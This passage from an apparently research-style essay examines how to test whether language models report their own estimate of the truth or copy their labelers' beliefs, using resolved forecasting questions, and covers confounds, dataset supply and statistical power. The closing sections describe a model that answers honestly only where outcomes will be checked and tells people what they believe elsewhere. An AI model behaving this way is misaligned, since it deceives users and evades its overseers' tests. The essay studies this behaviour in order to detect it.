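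For example, most geologists in 1930 rejected Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move, which later evidence confirmed. A model trained on text up to 1930 could have read both Wegener's evidence and the objections to it. If the model says that the continents probably don't move, it could be copying the geologists or weighing the same evidence itself. If it gives the theory a higher probability than they did, that is some evidence that it isn't just copying them, provided it doesn't do the same for theories they were right to reject. The tester would also have to estimate the geologists' beliefs from their writings, because nobody asked them for probabilities.

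There is some reason to hope for such a result, since no person could have read all the text talkie was trained on, and the evidence on a question may have been scattered across fields. Levine and colleagues propose testing whether models like theirs can come up with later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the xerographic copying that Chester Carlson patented in 1942. They also quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asking whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. They report no results for either, and Luo and colleagues leave forecasting from old text to future work.

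The closest thing to a result so far is in programming. Models trained on pre-1931 text wrote some correct programs in Python, a language created decades later, after being given a few examples. All were single lines or small changes to the examples. In the most impressive case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Talkie did infer something from unfamiliar material, but nobody in 1930 had recorded a belief about it that talkie could contradict.

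More recent cutoffs might give a better balance. Luo and colleagues describe families of models built for finance, with a separate model for each year's cutoff between 2000 and 2024. The largest has only 4 billion parameters, but many dated human forecasts exist for the later part of this period. A tester could match each question to the model whose training text ended just before people made their forecasts. The model would then have much of the evidence the forecasters had and, if the filtering worked, none of the outcomes.

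## Which confounds remain when nothing has leaked?

Even if the filtering works and a model has read none of the outcomes, confounds can still change the test's result for reasons unrelated to whether the model tracks the truth. If c, the coefficient on the outcome in M = a + bB + cY, is above zero, the model's answers contain something that the recorded beliefs lack. That could be the model's own estimate of the truth, but it could also be the belief of someone better informed, or the result of errors in the recorded beliefs or outcomes. Other confounds, such as evidence shared by the model and the labelers, lower c and make an honest model look like one that tracks beliefs.

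### Imitating better-informed people

A model trained on ordinary labelers' answers has also read text by people who know more than those labelers. It could learn to answer as a top forecaster would, which would make it more accurate than its labelers while it still tracked human belief. Suppose some top forecasters have the extra signal from the earlier example, which is right 80% of the time, and combine it correctly with the labelers' evidence. A model that simulates them gives the same answers as the honest model with that signal, so it also has b = 0.68 and c = 0.32.

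Some groups of people often predict more accurately than others. City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* reports that, one day before companies announced earnings, prediction markets were right about 78% of the outcomes and Wall Street analysts about 62%. If analysts had labeled a model's training data, the model could have beaten them by up to 16 points just by repeating what traders believed.

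Traders also differ in how much they improve a market's accuracy. The Jerusalem Post describes a working paper by Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues on 1.72 million accounts at Polymarket, a large prediction market. Roughly 3% of the traders accounted for most of the movement of prices toward the right answer. *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (2022) similarly found strong evidence for a theory in which a few informed traders set the price. A market price is therefore a more demanding comparison than a crowd's average opinion.

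This confound raises c. To correct for it, a tester can add the best forecasters' belief, T, to the equation:

M = a + bB + tT + cY.

A model that simulates the top forecasters now has t = 1 and c = 0. But the tester has to choose these forecasters by their results on earlier questions, and some will only have been lucky. LeCompte's *Wisdom of a Few?* reports that 44% of the skilled traders in the working paper remained skilled on data that hadn't been used to identify them. The chosen forecasters must also answer every question in the test. And the test becomes harder to pass, because an honest model that knows no more than the best people will have c = 0 too.

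Imitation is a limited explanation, because a model can't give a top forecaster's answer to a new question unless it has read that answer or can work it out from the evidence. If it can work it out, it has the relevant knowledge and is reporting it. But it might not report something that no person could have worked out.

### Wrong or disputed outcomes

On Polymarket, a participant proposes an answer and posts a bond, and the answer stands unless someone challenges it in time. A challenge can lead to a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports 1,604 disputes across 159,447 proposals, or about 1%. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports disputes in 0.4% of markets, and *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports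 them for about 1.5% of proposals.

A disputed question can still get the right final answer. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 3,323 UMA votes and finds that 54% ended in "too early", meaning that someone had proposed an answer before the rules allowed one. Only 2% ended in "unknown". But some votes do go wrong. One market in March 2025, with about $7 million in trades, was on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Liu and colleagues report that it resolved "yes" although the two countries hadn't reached a qualifying agreement.

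Other questions have no single right answer. Wen and colleagues describe a market with over $200 million in trades on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He appeared in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers that some traders considered a suit and others didn't, and the vote went to "no". *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) reports that a market on the 2024 World Blitz chess championship could mark only one outcome as true, although two winners were declared.

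A question can also change after people have forecast its answer. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications that question creators made to market rules. Most came after the system had formally opened the request for an answer but before anyone had proposed one. A forecast made before a clarification may therefore answer a slightly different question.

Programs that declare outcomes make mistakes too. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a Gemini 3 Pro agent research the answers to 1,499 questions, with Claude Opus 4.5 as a tiebreaker. An expert checked 100 of the answers and found four errors. Two were wrong answers, and two were questions the program should have annulled because the required data didn't exist. The paper estimates an error rate of 4.9%, with a range of 1.6% to 9.8%. In *Consistency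 Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) report a rate below 5% in their own testing of a different program.

Random errors lower c. If a resolver reversed 5% of the answers in the thousand-question example, the honest model's c would fall from 0.32 to about 0.28. The errors do more damage among surprising items, especially when labelers are confident. If the resolver reversed only 2% of the answers and the labelers' beliefs were 0.7 and 0.3, about 14 of 308 apparent surprises would be false. With beliefs of 0.97 and 0.03, there would be 19 false surprises and only 29 real ones.

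If the resolver and the tested model make the same mistakes, c goes up instead. Bosse and colleagues noticed that the Gemini agents tended to accept search snippets at face value, and that the agents wouldn't have annulled any question without the tiebreaker. A Gemini model under test might misread a question's rules the same way as a Gemini resolver and get credit for the wrong answer. The tester should at least use a resolver from a different developer, though Spiro found that models from different developers share errors too.

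A tester can't easily avoid disputes by choosing clearly worded questions. Wen and colleagues asked four language models to predict disputes from the market rules, and the best was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The alternative is to check answers by hand, which took 13 minutes per question in Bosse and colleagues' study. At that rate, checking all 1,499 questions would take about 325 hours. Checking only the 131 on which the Gemini agents disagreed would take 28 hours but would miss any errors the agents all made. Checking only the surprising items would remove false surprises but leave in the errors that happened to agree with the labelers.

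### Which questions people ask, and which get answered

People choose which questions to ask, and the tester can use only those that have been answered. Both kinds of selection favor questions that resolve quickly. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports that the median Manifold market about outside events ran for 33 days. Most questions in the Metaculus tournament used by *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* ran for one to eight weeks. In *WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark of 345 resolved questions, most of the answers date from the three months between December 2025 and February 2026. By contrast, the conjecture that Erdős posed in 1931 stayed open for 95 years.

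Most of the answers are also "no". Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, gives figures for Polymarket and for Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, and Bosse and colleagues give a rough figure for Metaculus:

| Questions | Share answered "yes" |
|---|---|
| Polymarket: sports, cryptocurrency and politics | 40.4% |
| Polymarket: politics only | 30.7% |
| Kalshi: all subjects | 38.1% |
| Kalshi: weather only | 24.0% |
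| Metaculus: yes-or-no questions | about 30% |
| Bosse and colleagues' generated questions | 29.1% |
| Metaculus tournament in *Agentic Forecasting* | 22% |

If 30% of the answers are "yes", a model that gives every question a probability of 0.3 has a Brier score of 0.21, as good as the labelers' score in the thousand-question example. The tester should therefore compare the model with this constant forecast rather than with a constant 0.5. Questions written from news reports have the opposite bias, toward "yes", as Paleka and colleagues showed in their study of evaluation pitfalls. In the study of consistency checks, a language model reduced this bias by changing the names and other key details in such questions, so that fewer had the answer "yes".

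Deadlines bias early results toward "yes". A question such as "Will this happen by 2036?" can resolve "yes" on any day before the deadline, but usually resolves "no" only when the deadline passes. Suppose 100 questions each ask whether something will happen within ten years, and 50 of the events do happen, spread evenly over the decade. After two years, ten questions will have resolved, all of them "yes". Labelers who gave each event a 50% chance were calibrated, but their estimates look far too low on these ten, while a model that always predicts "yes" gets all ten right.

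To avoid this, the tester should select questions by the date they were due to resolve. The study of consistency checks did this for its Metaculus and Manifold questions, keeping only those that were due to resolve between May and mid-August 2024 and did resolve in that period. This excludes all the long-running questions that resolved early. The tester should not discard some of the "no" questions to balance the answers, because that would select questions by outcome.

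None of this helps with questions that are still open. For those, the same study proposes testing whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another, for example whether its probabilities that an event will and won't happen add up to 1. It comes with 3,000 such checks on questions that resolve by 2028. More consistent models also tended to forecast more accurately on questions with known answers. But a model that simulates a consistent person would pass these checks too, so passing them can't replace outcomes as a test of whether a model tracks its labelers' beliefs.

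### Labelers with private information

Some labelers have evidence that the others lack, and an insider may already know the answer. When such a labeler disagrees with everyone else, the disagreement is strong evidence about the outcome.

In the hours before the United States and Israel struck Iran on 28 February 2026, six new Polymarket accounts bought "yes" shares in a market on whether the United States would strike by that date. Mitts and Ofir (2026), in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, report that the accounts earned about $1.2 million in total. One placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% probability. In another case, US prosecutors accuse a soldier of using classified information about the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, to make a profit of over $404,000 on bets of $33,000. He pleaded not guilty (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. soldier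 pleads not guilty to using intel on Maduro raid*, 2026), and by August he was seeking to have the case dismissed (ABC News, *Soldier charged over Polymarket trades seeks dismissal*, 2026).

Such trades may be common. In a Columbia Law School interview, *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts says he and Ofir found more than 210,000 suspicious bets over two years, with a success rate of nearly 70%. Suspicious bets aren't proof of inside knowledge, and Mitts says the scope of the problem is open to debate. Insiders also don't always move the price. *SoK* (2025) describes a market with $44 million in trades on whom a documentary would name. The filmmakers presumably knew, but the price didn't clearly reflect their knowledge.

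Private information in the recorded beliefs makes honest models look worse. Suppose insiders push the price all the way to the right answer on 10% of the thousand questions. Any departure from the price on those questions is then a mistake. The weight w measures whether outcomes tend to differ from the price in the same direction as the model's forecasts. For the honest model with the extra signal, w would fall from 1 to about 0.81, even though its forecasts haven't changed.

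The experiment with two copies of a model has a similar weakness. If one labeler often has inside knowledge, the copy trained on that person's labels may learn more about the world and give better answers to new questions. The copies' answers will then differ in the same direction as the labelers' beliefs, so d will be above zero although both copies are honest. The tester can reduce this effect by adding the outcome to the equation:

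M₁ − M₂ = k + d(B₁ − B₂) + eY.

Here e measures how much closer one copy is to the truth, and d measures how much the copies follow their labelers among questions with the same outcome.

A simpler precaution is to leave out questions whose answer someone already knows or controls, such as questions about military operations, company announcements and personal plans. But that is a large loss, because questions whose answers only some people know are the ones most like the SmartVault. For those, the tester can recruit labelers who have no access to the answer instead of using a market price.

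### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can affect what happens, as in the earlier example of depositors who cause a bank to fail because they expect it to. *ForesightFlow* (2026) notes that journalists, donors and institutions cite market probabilities when deciding how to respond to events. A donor who reads that a candidate has a 5% chance may stop giving, lowering the chance further, while a government that reads that an epidemic is likely may prevent it.

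A self-fulfilling forecast brings belief and truth closer together, which makes the question less useful for telling them apart. If the forecast is self-defeating, the labelers look overconfident. Suppose people give each of many outbreaks a 70% chance, governments respond, and only 40% happen. A model could then get a better Brier score than the labelers just by lowering every high forecast, as it could with any overconfident labelers. This doesn't affect c if each level of belief has its own constant.

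Markets in which people ask about their own plans are an extreme case. Chen and colleagues studied 6,150 of these markets on Manifold, with questions such as whether the creator would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The creator can see the price, trade on it and then decide what to do. These markets resolved "yes" 4.4 percentage points less often than their final prices implied. Public bets might encourage people to keep their plans or make them feel they've already achieved something, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier research supporting each effect. Their data can't separate the two because nobody tested the same plans without a market. The study does show that the creators' private information matters, since their own orders supplied 38% of the price's movement toward the outcome, compared with 9% in markets about outside events.

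Bettors can also try to change an outcome for money. CryptoPotato's *US Soldier Charged With Using Classified Intel to Win $400K on Polymarket* reports that Kalshi suspended three US political candidates who had traded on their own elections, two of them with less than $100. French authorities are investigating whether someone used a hair dryer on an airport's temperature sensor to win bets on the weather, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders*. Heating the sensor would change the recorded outcome without changing the weather, so a model with an accurate forecast would be marked wrong and c would fall.

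These cases concern people with a stake in the result, and none shows that a published probability changed an outcome by itself. A tester could measure that effect by collecting forecasts privately and publishing a random half. Keeping every forecast secret until its question resolves would prevent the effect, but would also rule out the public archives that supply most of the data. Questions whose answers are already fixed but unknown, such as whether a conjecture is true, avoid the problem without secrecy because no forecast can change the answer.

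### Labels that differ from beliefs

The regression treats the recorded label as the labeler's belief, but the two can differ. This may not matter for a model trained on the labels, because it would learn to copy them. It matters more for a finished model, which may have learned people's real opinions from their writing.

Suppose every labeler's true belief is 0.7 or 0.3, as before, but the recorded number is randomly 0.2 too high or too low. A label of 0.5 can then come from a belief of 0.7 or a belief of 0.3, and the events believed to be 0.7 likely happen more often. A model that repeats the true beliefs will therefore seem to predict which events labeled 0.5 will happen, and its c will be about 0.09 when it should be 0. Using a separate constant for each label doesn't help, because the error is in the label.

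A tester could easily create an extreme version of this problem by accident. Chen and colleagues found that at least 90% of the Manifold markets they studied opened at the default probability of 50%. A tester who recorded the opening price as the crowd's belief would therefore have the same B for almost every question. The equation would then omit all the variation in real beliefs, and a model that repeated those beliefs would have a c of about 0.16.

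Later prices are better, but they aren't simply averages of what traders believe. Le found that political prices on Kalshi were too close to 50%, so that a contract priced at 70 cents a week before it resolved had about an 83% chance of paying out. The distortion varies by subject, with events priced at 75 cents happening about 89% of the time in politics and 69% in weather. A model could raise its c just by giving political events a higher probability than weather events with the same price. To prevent this, the tester should adjust prices separately for each subject, which requires enough resolved questions in each.

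Thin trading adds further noise. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers placed random trades on Manifold. Chen and colleagues report that such trades moved prices for weeks, and moved them more in markets with fewer traders. The date of a purchase can also mislead, because about a quarter of the purchases by people other than the creator filled a limit order. A limit order is an offer to trade at a set price and can stay open for a long time, so one side of the trade may reflect an opinion from well before the recorded date.

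Forecasters who see the crowd's estimate may also move toward it before they answer. Their labels will then vary less than their private beliefs, and if a model learned those beliefs elsewhere, its answers will seem to contain information beyond what the labelers believed. Rounding is a much less serious problem. If labelers round to the nearest ten points, the error is at most five points, and in the thousand-question example a belief-tracking model's c would rise by less than 0.01. Rounding matters more near 0 and 1, since a label of 0 can stand for any probability from 0 to 0.05.

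The best remedy is to ask people for their probabilities privately, before they see anyone else's, and pay them by a proper score such as the Brier score. The tester can also ask twice, with enough time or enough other questions in between for people to forget their first answers, then use the agreement between the two answers to estimate how much of the variation is noise and correct the coefficients for it. Asking twice roughly doubles the cost of labeling, and this remedy can't be applied to forecasts that people have already recorded.

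### How badly each kind of question suffers

The ratings in this table are rough judgments, not measurements.

| Confound | Forecasts | Unsolved problems | Overturned findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating better-informed people | Severe: a small minority forecasts much better than the rest | Moderate: specialists and other researchers hold different opinions | Severe: some researchers may have doubted a finding before it failed |
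| Wrong or disputed outcomes | Slight to moderate: about 1% of market answers are disputed, and programs make errors on up to about 5% | Slight with a Lean proof, moderate without one | Severe: the result can depend on the criterion for success |
| Selection of questions | Moderate: most are short, and most answers are "no" | Severe: only the tractable ones get answers | Severe for lists of reversals, moderate for replication projects |
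| Private information | Moderate, but severe for military and company secrets | Slight: few people have an unpublished proof | Slight to moderate: some researchers may know of unpublished failures |
| Forecasts that change outcomes | Slight for most events, severe for personal plans | None for the answer itself | Slight: the replication team could see the forecasts |
| Labels that differ from beliefs | Moderate: prices need adjusting | Severe: polls usually record votes, not probabilities | Severe for medical practices, moderate for replication markets |

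## How large could such datasets be?

Many of the remedies for these confounds require discarding questions, so a tester needs a large supply to start with. The prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi have together resolved more than five million questions, but few of these can test a current model. Sources of questions whose answers already exist when people judge them are far smaller.

### What exists now

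Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, counted 3,290,907 Polymarket markets on 1 September 2026, of which 3,077,506 had resolved. Two counts from late April are much lower: *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) has 1,295,860 markets and *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) has 911,237. Polymarket has grown since April, but the two April counts also differ from each other by almost 400,000, so the total evidently also depends on how researchers collect and count markets.

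A single question can also be split across several markets. Polymarket listed the 2024 US presidential election as a set of linked yes-or-no markets, one each for Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, Joe Biden and other candidates.

*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2025) uses data on over 300,000 Kalshi contracts. Less than a year later, Kalshi's own researchers analyzed 2.24 million resolved markets, according to *Event contract data used as probability gauge, Kalshi study finds* (Srinivasan, 2026). Sites that choose their questions more carefully accumulate data slowly. Hypermind had 1,141 resolved markets in 12 years, or about 95 a year, according to *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026).

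A market price combines many people's beliefs, but training copies of a model on different labelers requires each labeler's own beliefs. The data company Dune notes that Polymarket's trade data includes account addresses and Kalshi's doesn't. A tester could therefore follow one Polymarket account across many questions. But someone who buys "yes" at 62 cents reveals only that they probably think the chance is above 62%.

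Users of forecasting sites state probabilities directly. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected 48,754 questions and 7,174,607 user forecasts from five platforms. *ForecastBench* (2024) takes questions from similar sites and adds others generated from statistics with a template, such as whether protests in Niger will increase by at least 10%. Datasets that a program generates from news usually have no human forecasts. One example is OpenForesight, which Chandak and colleagues built to train their model.

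| Source | Count and date | Counted by | Human beliefs from before the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 3,077,506 resolved markets, September 2026 | Jia and colleagues | Trades by account, but no stated probabilities |
| Kalshi | 2.24 million resolved markets, August 2026 | Srinivasan | Prices only |
| Metaculus | 5,463 resolved questions, undated | Metaculus | Individual probabilities, published as a crowd forecast |
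| Manifold | 1,725 selected questions, 2024 | Halawi and colleagues | Trades by account, but no stated probabilities |
| Good Judgment Open | 1,005 selected questions, 2024 | Halawi and colleagues | Individual probabilities, published as a crowd forecast |
| Hypermind | 1,141 resolved markets, July 2026 | Servan-Schreiber | Prices |
| ForecastBench | 2,042 questions from three sites and 4,375 from statistics, 2024 | *ForecastBench* | Individual probabilities for the surveyed questions |
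| Five platforms combined | 5,516 questions selected from 48,754, 2024 | Halawi and colleagues | 7.2 million forecasts on the full collection |
| OpenForesight | 52,183 questions, 2025 | Chandak and colleagues | None |
| Other sets generated from news | 5,620 questions | Turtel and colleagues | None |
| | 2,621 questions | Paleka and colleagues | None |
| | 248 questions | *WorldReasoner* | None |
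| Replication markets | 103 findings, 2021 | Gordon and colleagues | Individual probabilities from surveys |
| SCORE replications | 164 papers, April 2026 | Tyner and colleagues | Individual judgments, mostly on papers nobody has replicated |
| Medical reversals | 396 reversals, 2019 | Herrera-Perez and colleagues | None |
| Erdős problems | 565 solved, 2026 | Quanta Magazine | No systematic record |

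The rows for Manifold and Good Judgment Open count only questions that Halawi and colleagues selected, so they understate what the sites hold.

### From millions of questions to a few hundred

The number of usable questions falls quickly in the set that Halawi and colleagues built. Of the 48,754 questions, 33,664 had yes-or-no answers. The researchers removed questions that were badly defined or attracted little interest, split multiple-choice questions into yes-or-no ones, and were left with 5,516. Only 914 of these opened after June 2023, when the training text of the models they tested ended. The crowd favored the right side 77% of the time, so about 210 of the 914 would be surprising items.

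It is harder to say how many of the 210 a model might forecast more accurately than the crowd. The system that Halawi and colleagues built did best relative to the crowd when three conditions held: the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the question was in the earlier part of its open period, and the system had found at least five relevant articles. All three held for 22% of the forecasts. On these, the system's Brier score was 0.240 and the crowd's was 0.247, a difference that could be due to chance.

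If a tester picked one forecast date at random for each of the 914 questions, about 200 of these forecasts would meet the conditions. The crowd favored the wrong side on 46% of such forecasts, so about 90 would be surprising. The tester can apply the conditions without knowing any outcomes, so this selection doesn't bias the test.

The training text of current models probably includes the answers to all 914 questions and to those in older sets, such as the 6,707 questions of *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022). Polymarket is the obvious source of newer questions. The table compares the two for a model whose training text ends in April 2026.

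| Step | Five platforms, 2024 | Polymarket, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 48,754 | 3,290,907 |
| Resolved | not reported separately | 3,077,506 |
| Resolved, with a recorded belief | 5,516 after selection | 2,402,991 |
| Resolved after the model's cutoff | 914 | about 1.1 million |
| Enough trading, information and time | already selected | about 240,000 |
| Surprising | about 210 | about 24,000 (illustrative: 10%) |
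| Model plausibly knows more | about 90 (illustrative) | 240 to 2,400 (illustrative: 1% to 10%) |

The figure of 1.1 million is a rough estimate, the difference between the 2,441,701 markets with trades that Jia and colleagues found in September and the count in *Polymarket-v1 Database* for April. The estimate depends on both having counted the same way and on nearly all the new markets having resolved. The next row uses the rate from *Resolution-Aware Perpetual Futures on Binary Prediction Markets* (2026), which processed 61,087 markets seen during one week of April and kept 13,298, about a fifth, after checking their descriptions, trading activity, lifetime and resolution data.

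The share of surprising items depends on when the tester reads the price. Hoffman (2026), in *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy*, reports that Kalshi's prices had a Brier score of 0.02 just before markets closed and about 0.09 three months earlier. If prices are calibrated, these scores limit the share of surprises. Let m be the probability that the price gives to the less likely side. That side wins a fraction m of the time, and the expected Brier score is m(1 − m), which is between m/2 and m because m can't exceed one half. The share of surprises is therefore between one and two times the Brier score, or 2–4% just before closing and 9–18% three months earlier.

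The low frequency of "yes" answers suggests a similar range for how often crowds are wrong. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports that, in its ForecastBench sample, the answer was "yes" for 11% of the questions from Polymarket, 15% from Metaculus and 18% from Manifold. A crowd that always favored "no" would be wrong only on those questions.

The last row matters most, and nobody has measured it. Basketball shows why the share could be very low. Jia and colleagues tested prices on 1,136 markets for professional games in 2026 and found a Brier score of 0.203, so between 20% and 41% of the results should have been surprising. They then trained a model on price movements, trading volume and the activity of individual accounts, but its predictions were no more accurate than the prices. A language model could have other information, such as injury reports, but most of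 what decides a close game happens during the game.

Results from forecasting tournaments are less discouraging but still unfavorable. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites four quarterly Metaculus tournaments, ending in mid-2025, in which a team of professional forecasters outscored a team of the best bots, three times by a statistically significant margin. Models have improved since then, and a forecaster who is worse overall can still know something the others don't, so the figures of 1% and 10% are only meant to show how much the total depends on this step.

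### How many items a test needs

Suppose a tester measures how often a model sides with the outcome on n surprising items. If the true share is p, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model sided with the outcome on 50% of 300 items that the labelers got wrong, the 95% margin of error would be ±5.7 percentage points. This result would distinguish the model from one that copies the labelers, which would never side with the outcome on these items.

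A test using only the surprising items wouldn't distinguish a model that tracks the truth from a contrarian one, so the tester also needs questions that the labelers got right. If the tester matches the 300 surprising items with 300 of these and compares the model's answers on the two groups, the margin of error on the difference is about ±8 percentage points.

The formula assumes that the items are independent, but questions about the same event often go right or wrong together. If they come in groups of m, and answers within a group have a correlation of ρ, then n items count as only

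n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For groups of 10 with a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7. The 300 items then count as about 81 independent items, and the margin of error grows from ±6 to about ±11 points.

| Surprising items | Margin if independent | In groups of 10, they count as | Margin in groups of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±10 points | 27 | ±19 points |
| 300 | ±6 points | 81 | ±11 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 270 | ±6 points |
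| 3,000 | ±2 points | 811 | ±3 points |

Writing more questions about the same events hardly helps. With 30 events and a correlation of 0.3 between questions about the same event, the dataset can never count as more than 30 / 0.3 = 100 independent questions, even with a thousand questions per event. One question about each of 300 unrelated events would count as 300.

Prediction markets contain many such groups. Jia and colleagues used 76 markets to study inflation forecasts, but these covered only 13 monthly figures, because there were separate markets for different ranges of the same figure. Dune matched 1,858 markets to the chipmaker Nvidia in 90 days. A tester should choose one question per event or calculate the margin from the number of events. Halawi and colleagues acknowledge that their standard errors treat the data as independent and are probably too small.

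The regression M = a + bB + cY uses all the questions, not only the surprising ones. In the thousand-question example, an honest model with the extra signal would have c = 0.32, with a margin of about ±0.03. With 300 questions, of which only 90 are surprising, the margin would be ±0.05, still small enough to show that c is above zero.

A model that knows only slightly more than its labelers is much harder to detect. Suppose its true c is 0.05 and its answers also vary by about 0.2 for reasons unrelated to the labelers or the outcome. The margin would be about ±0.05 with 300 questions and ±0.03 with 1,000, even before allowing for groups. The 103 findings from the replication markets could reveal a large advantage over the traders but not one this small.

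### Ways to enlarge the supply

The most direct way to build such a dataset is to pay people to forecast questions written by a program. This works only if the program writes the questions before the results are known. Chandak and colleagues started with 248,321 news articles, generated 744,963 candidate questions and kept 52,183. The answer to each question appears in the article it came from, so the result was already public when the question was written. If a tester instead ran Turtel and colleagues' program on today's news, people could answer the questions before anyone knew the results.

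Suppose a forecast takes five minutes and labelers earn $18 an hour, so each judgment costs $1.50. If 15% of outcomes are surprising, getting 300 surprising items requires 2,000 questions, and having ten people answer each one would cost $30,000. Checking took Bosse and colleagues 13 minutes per question. At that rate, an expert would need about 433 hours to confirm all the outcomes, which would add $26,000 at $60 an hour. Programs could do most of the checking for less, but with error rates of up to about 5%, they would wrongly record some outcomes as surprising.

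The tester can get these answers quickly by asking about the near future. Paleka and colleagues generated 2,621 questions that resolved within about seven weeks in 2024. But the Kalshi scores suggest that people are surprised less often as an event approaches, so a tester who shortens the wait will often need more questions. Very short markets may also lack a price that shows what people believed. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) leaves out the last 48 hours of every market because prices then move mechanically toward the outcome. That rule would exclude every price from a market that lasts a day.

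Another approach is to ask experts about results that exist but aren't yet public, such as those in papers a journal has accepted. If ten experts each received $20 per paper, again an illustrative price, 1,000 papers would cost $200,000. In BrainBench, individual experts were wrong on about 37% of findings, so 1,000 papers should provide several hundred surprises even if the experts' combined judgment was much better.

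Hospitals could collect similar judgments as part of their ordinary work. If radiologists wrote down exact probabilities instead of broad categories, every biopsy would provide a question that was answered only after labeling. Because the records are private, a model is unlikely to have been trained on them, but a tester would also need permission and strong safeguards to use them.

For scientific findings, the SCORE project has already paid for forecasts on 3,000 papers. Anyone who replicates one that has no replication result yet adds an item to the test without recruiting forecasters. But a replication is a new study and costs far more than the forecasts.

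### What money can't buy

Nobody recorded what doctors believed before the 396 medical reversals, and more spending can't recover those beliefs, so the surprise of each reversal can't be calculated. Asking doctors before future trials report their results would solve this for new reversals, but these accumulate slowly. The review of one leading journal found 146 in ten years, or about 15 a year.

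Famous open problems have the opposite shortage. A tester could poll every specialist on P versus NP tomorrow, but no budget guarantees an answer.

Confident mistakes are also rare when labelers are calibrated. If labelers are 97% sure of their answers, finding 300 surprises takes 10,000 questions, and if they are 99% sure, it takes 30,000. Confident mistakes are the cases closest to the SmartVault, where people feel certain that the diamond is safe. A tester could look for fields in which experts are overconfident, but the experts may become more cautious once they learn about their mistakes.

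Few long-term questions can be used to test current models, because the answers take years to arrive. A forecast for 2036 cannot be checked until then, and developers will have replaced the model many times by that point. Questions about large events are also scarce, because there are few wars, pandemics and national elections.

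## Would passing show that a model is truthful about questions that never get an answer?

Passing would not show this by itself. A tester can score only questions that get an answer, and some of the questions people most need to ask will never get one. If a thief tricks the SmartVault's camera using physics that no human understands, nobody may ever learn that the diamond is gone. A model could report its best estimate wherever an answer will eventually arrive and its labelers' beliefs everywhere else. It would have the same b and c as an honest model, because a tester can fit M = a + bB + cY only to questions with a known Y.

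### Honesty only where answers get checked

Training could reward this policy without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer scores a model against outcomes when they exist and against labelers' beliefs when they don't. Let r be the probability, as far as the model can tell, that the outcome will decide its score. Let P be the model's own estimate of the chance of "yes". If the penalty is the squared distance between the model's answer and the outcome or belief, the part of the expected penalty that depends on the answer is

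r(M − P)² + (1 − r)(M − B)²,

which is smallest when

M = rP + (1 − r)B.

If the model can't distinguish questions that will resolve from those that won't, r is the same for all of them, and the model shifts every answer toward the labelers' beliefs, including the answers the tester can score. If it can distinguish them, r is close to 1 for some questions and close to 0 for others. Suppose the labelers give "yes" a probability of 0.7 on two questions, and the model's own estimate is 0.37 on both. A model that can distinguish them would answer 0.37 to "Will the governor win re-election?" but 0.7 to "Would the governor have won without the scandal?", because no election will settle the second question.

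In a 2021 proposal, *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Paul Christiano described a related policy, which he calls the instrumental policy, where a model learns to tell people what they want to hear. He expected this to become a severe problem eventually, though not in models like GPT-3. He was particularly concerned about the step from questions that people can answer with a very thorough analysis to questions that they never get right. Questions answered only after labeling add to the first group, but the second group still has no labels.

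### What the impossibility theorems prove

Friedl and colleagues make the problem precise with causal influence diagrams, which show what causes what, including an agent's decision and its reward. An answer y to a question about Y is *truthful* if Y = y. It is *honest* if y is the value the agent considers most likely, given what it has observed. If a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, he will occasionally make an honest call that isn't truthful. A referee also does this if he overrules a correct linesman because he wrongly believes the linesman took a bribe.

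A truth-tracking model is honest in this sense, except that it reports a probability, while the agent in the paper names only the most likely answer. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers coincide if the agent is capable enough and its observations determine the answer. The second condition doesn't hold for an election that hasn't happened yet. Rewarding correct answers still encourages honesty in that case, because naming the most likely answer gives the agent the best chance of a reward.

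The paper then adds an evaluator, which rewards the agent for matching the evaluator's own best guess. An *evaluation simulator* is an agent that gives the answer the evaluator believes. It generalizes the human simulator, since the evaluator could also be a program.

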